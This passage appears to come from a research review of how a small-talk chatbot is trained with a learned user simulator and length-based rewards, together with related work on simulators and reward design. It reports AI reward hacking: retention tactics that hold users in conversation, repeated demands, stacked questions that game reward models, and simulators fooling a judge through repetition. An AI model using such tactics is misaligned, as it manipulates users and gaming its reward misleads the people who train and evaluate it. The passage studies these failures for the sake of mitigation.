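The reported average treats the number of exchanges as a fifth rating. This average rises by 0.12 from supervised training to the full method, but length contributes 0.08 of that, leaving about 0.04 from the other four ratings. The average also has no upper limit, since a chatbot that kept people talking for 20 exchanges would score 4.8 even with the lowest possible rating on everything else.

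People talked to the chatbot for longer after training but didn't find it more engaging. Length rose from 4.53 to 4.95 exchanges, while engagingness went from 2.79 to 2.77. With 100 conversations per chatbot, a difference of 0.02 is almost certainly within chance, so training had no clear effect on engagingness. The increase in length is also uncertain. If the lengths had a standard deviation of 2.5 exchanges, a difference of 0.42 would be 1.2 standard errors.

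GPT-5, which Peng and colleagues used as an automatic judge, was more favorable, rating engagingness at 3.70 after supervised training and 3.82 after the full method. But it rated conversations generated on the test set, while the experts had talked to the chatbots themselves. A simulated player who keeps answering cheerfully may make a chatbot look more engaging than it is.

The full method's gain in length over plain GRPO was also much smaller with people (8%) than in simulated conversations (27%). One possible reason is that the chatbot learned habits that work on this particular simulator, which was apparently used for both training and the automatic test. But Peng and colleagues don't say what ended the experts' conversations, and a person who has agreed to hold 80 of them might stay through a dull one or stop a good one early.

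### No direct test for loops or retention tactics

Peng and colleagues set out to address repetitive questions and forced retention, but they never count how often either occurs. In a stress test reported in the appendices, the experts played contradictory, aggressive, manipulative and suicidal users. The full method scored at least as high as plain GRPO with all four kinds of user, but the test did not measure whether the chatbot repeats itself or tries to stop people from leaving.

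The closest evidence is the variety of the chatbot's language, measured as the ratio of distinct word pairs to all word pairs. This ratio rose from 0.920 to 0.964 after training, which makes frequent verbatim loops unlikely. It is weak evidence about whether the chatbot asks the same thing in new words or finds a new excuse each time the player wants to leave.

The chatbot's instructions also forbid retention tactics, such as using "Wait" or "Don't rush" to hold on to the player, and state that replies without substance "will be considered invalid". Peng and colleagues don't describe any penalty for breaking these rules. They gave all the chatbots the same instructions, so a lack of such phrases could be due to the instructions rather than the reward. The instructions also require replies to include specific questions, so frequent questions wouldn't show that training had encouraged them.

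It's unclear whether the simulated player would leave a repetitive loop. Real players probably do, and the simulator learned from real players. But it is also a language model, so after nine messages that begin with "Continue", it may assign a high probability to a tenth simply because of the repetition. Fine-tuning should correct this for ordinary conversations, but loops were probably rare in the training data. One could easily test this by giving the simulator the loop about names and ages and measuring the probability of "Terminate" after each pass.

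A more accurate simulator could even make the problem of retention tactics worse. In the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people sent several more messages after a chatbot promised to say one more thing. A simulator that predicted this correctly would give the promise a high immediate reward. Looking ahead would help if the player soon left anyway, but the rewards in this system stop when the conversation ends, so the chatbot isn't penalized if a player feels manipulated and never comes back.

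Peng and colleagues also didn't compare their simulator with hand-written stopping rules. A comparison would require training the same chatbot once with each, then having people judge both versions and count the repeated questions. Learned termination is a plausible improvement, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents loops better than the older rules.

### Stopping by instruction

Other simulators use a language model with only written instructions to decide when to stop. In *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing chatbots that recommend products, one of the simulators uses a separate prompt before each message to decide whether the user continues. This takes much less work than collecting millions of chats, but the model may end conversations at different points than real people would, as the simulated player did before fine-tuning.

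*SPASM* (2026), a system that generates conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot, has stricter instructions. A separate detector sees only the last few messages and may end the conversation only if the user's last message clearly signals that they are finished, such as "thanks" or "that's all", and contains no question. This rule would probably end an exchange of goodbyes quickly, but it would not end the loop about names and ages, because none of the loop's three lines signals an ending and two are questions.

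Comparing a simulator's decisions to leave with people's decisions is a more direct check than a correlation. For *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine people each took the role of a user who had asked an ambiguous question. They read the recorded conversation, so the researchers could compare where the simulator had stopped with where a person would. Peng and colleagues could use the same test on conversations with retention tactics, where their simulator most needs checking.

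### Agents that exploit agreeable simulators

Language models that play users are usually too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones. Of GPT-4o's turns, 49.0% were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's turns. Where a real customer complained that something was ridiculous, the simulators often redirected the conversation politely. The paper calls this an "easy mode" for the systems under test.

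An agreeable simulated user is a particular problem for conversation-length rewards, because it politely answers every question, including repeated ones. Negotiating chatbots had already learned by 2017 to repeat the same demand to a partner that gave in too easily. Training with an agreeable simulator would repeatedly reward this persistence.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows that agents exploit a predictable simulator. Its researchers trained agents to complete tasks for a user played by DeepSeek-V3.2. They set the sampling temperature to 0.1 in one version, which made the user's messages nearly the same every time, and to 1.0 in the other, which made them vary. The agent trained with the predictable user seemed to learn better, and it kept its high scores in tests with that same user. But when a different model played the user, that agent's performance got worse as training continued, while the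 agent trained with the varied user held up.

The simulator used by Peng and colleagues imitates a different player in each conversation, but all of these players come from a single model with fixed weights, so they may share weaknesses that the chatbot could exploit. Testing the chatbot with a second simulator, trained separately on other players' chats, could show whether it does so and how much of the increase from 3.91 to 5.23 exchanges remains.

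More realistic simulated users can also make the trained system better for people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes an automated search for programs that generate varied personalities, including unclear, impatient and secretive users. Annotators took the resulting users for human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as ordinary simulators. In a study with live users, training with these personalities raised task success by 23% compared with training with the default simulators. These tasks had clear goals, so we can't conclude from the study whether realistic users also improve small talk.

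*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that research on training assistants with simulated users consistently relies on language models told to play a role, despite growing evidence that these are poor substitutes for people. *MIMESIS* instead uses a trained simulator and turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. A chatbot could learn from these notes that the user stayed in the conversation only out of politeness.

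### Simulators that learn to fool a judge

A simulator can also learn to hack its reward if it is trained on a poor one. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small language model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. In one version, the reward came from a second language model, the judge, which scored how closely each message matched the real one in meaning and information. The judge's scores rose steadily, but the messages became less human.

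The table gives the average log-probability each version assigned to what people actually said, and values closer to zero are better. The last column shows how often annotators preferred the simulated message to the real one, so 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Training | Log-probability of real messages | Preferred to the real message |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation of real messages | −1.72 | 47.25% |
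| Judge's scores | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning before each message | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of real messages, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Gandhi and colleagues list very long messages, unnecessary questions and verbatim repetition of recent turns among the tricks that fooled the judge, but they don't say how common each was. The model did learn this repetition from a reward, although the reward had nothing to do with conversation length. They filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on message length, but this led to other tricks. A much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was harder to fool but too expensive to use in training.

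Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their simulator only to imitate real chats. Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that this was a good choice, at least compared with using a weak judge.

Several other groups do train simulators with rewards. The reward model in *MUSE* (2026) was trained on experts' scores to judge whether a message sounds human, fits the user's profile and follows from the conversation. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a large language model to distinguish simulated messages from human ones, and reports reward hacking in early experiments. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that several rewards meant to make simulators sound natural made them sound less natural than having no such reward. Its solution is to keep retraining the model that distinguishes simulated users from real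 ones, so that a trick stops working once the model has learned to recognize it. Li and colleagues used a similar discriminator for chatbots in 2017.

### Rewarding progress instead of turns

A sum of positive rewards grows with every turn, even with a better simulator. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, where they trained chatbots to learn about a user during the conversation. Their method, CURIO, rewards a chatbot for working out which of several predefined types of user it is talking to. When they rewarded the accuracy of this guess at every turn, conversations became longer and worse. Rewarding only the improvement in accuracy avoided this.

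The reason is simple arithmetic. If $a_t$ is the accuracy after turn $t$, the improvements over $n$ turns add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (a_t - a_{t-1}) = a_n - a_0$$

Suppose the accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there. Ten further turns add 8 to the total reward if each turn's reward is the accuracy itself, and nothing if it is the improvement in accuracy. Rewarding improvement therefore gives a chatbot that has already identified the user's type no incentive to prolong the conversation.

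The same approach wouldn't work with the simulated player's willingness to stay. Knowledge about a user remains after the conversation ends, but willingness to stay has fallen to zero by the time the player leaves. Conversations that start at the same value and end with the player leaving would therefore all have the same total improvement, whether they were good or bad. To use this approach for small talk, designers would need to measure something that lasts after a good conversation, such as what the player learned or how they feel.

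Another option is to average the rewards, so that extra turns add nothing by themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a chatbot trained this way with a simulated patient. Its reward was the average score of up to four replies, but it still learned to game the reward model, for example by stacking several questions in one reply. It had learned the same habit when trained to write single replies to recorded conversations. The researchers had more success when they added penalties for such patterns as they appeared during training.
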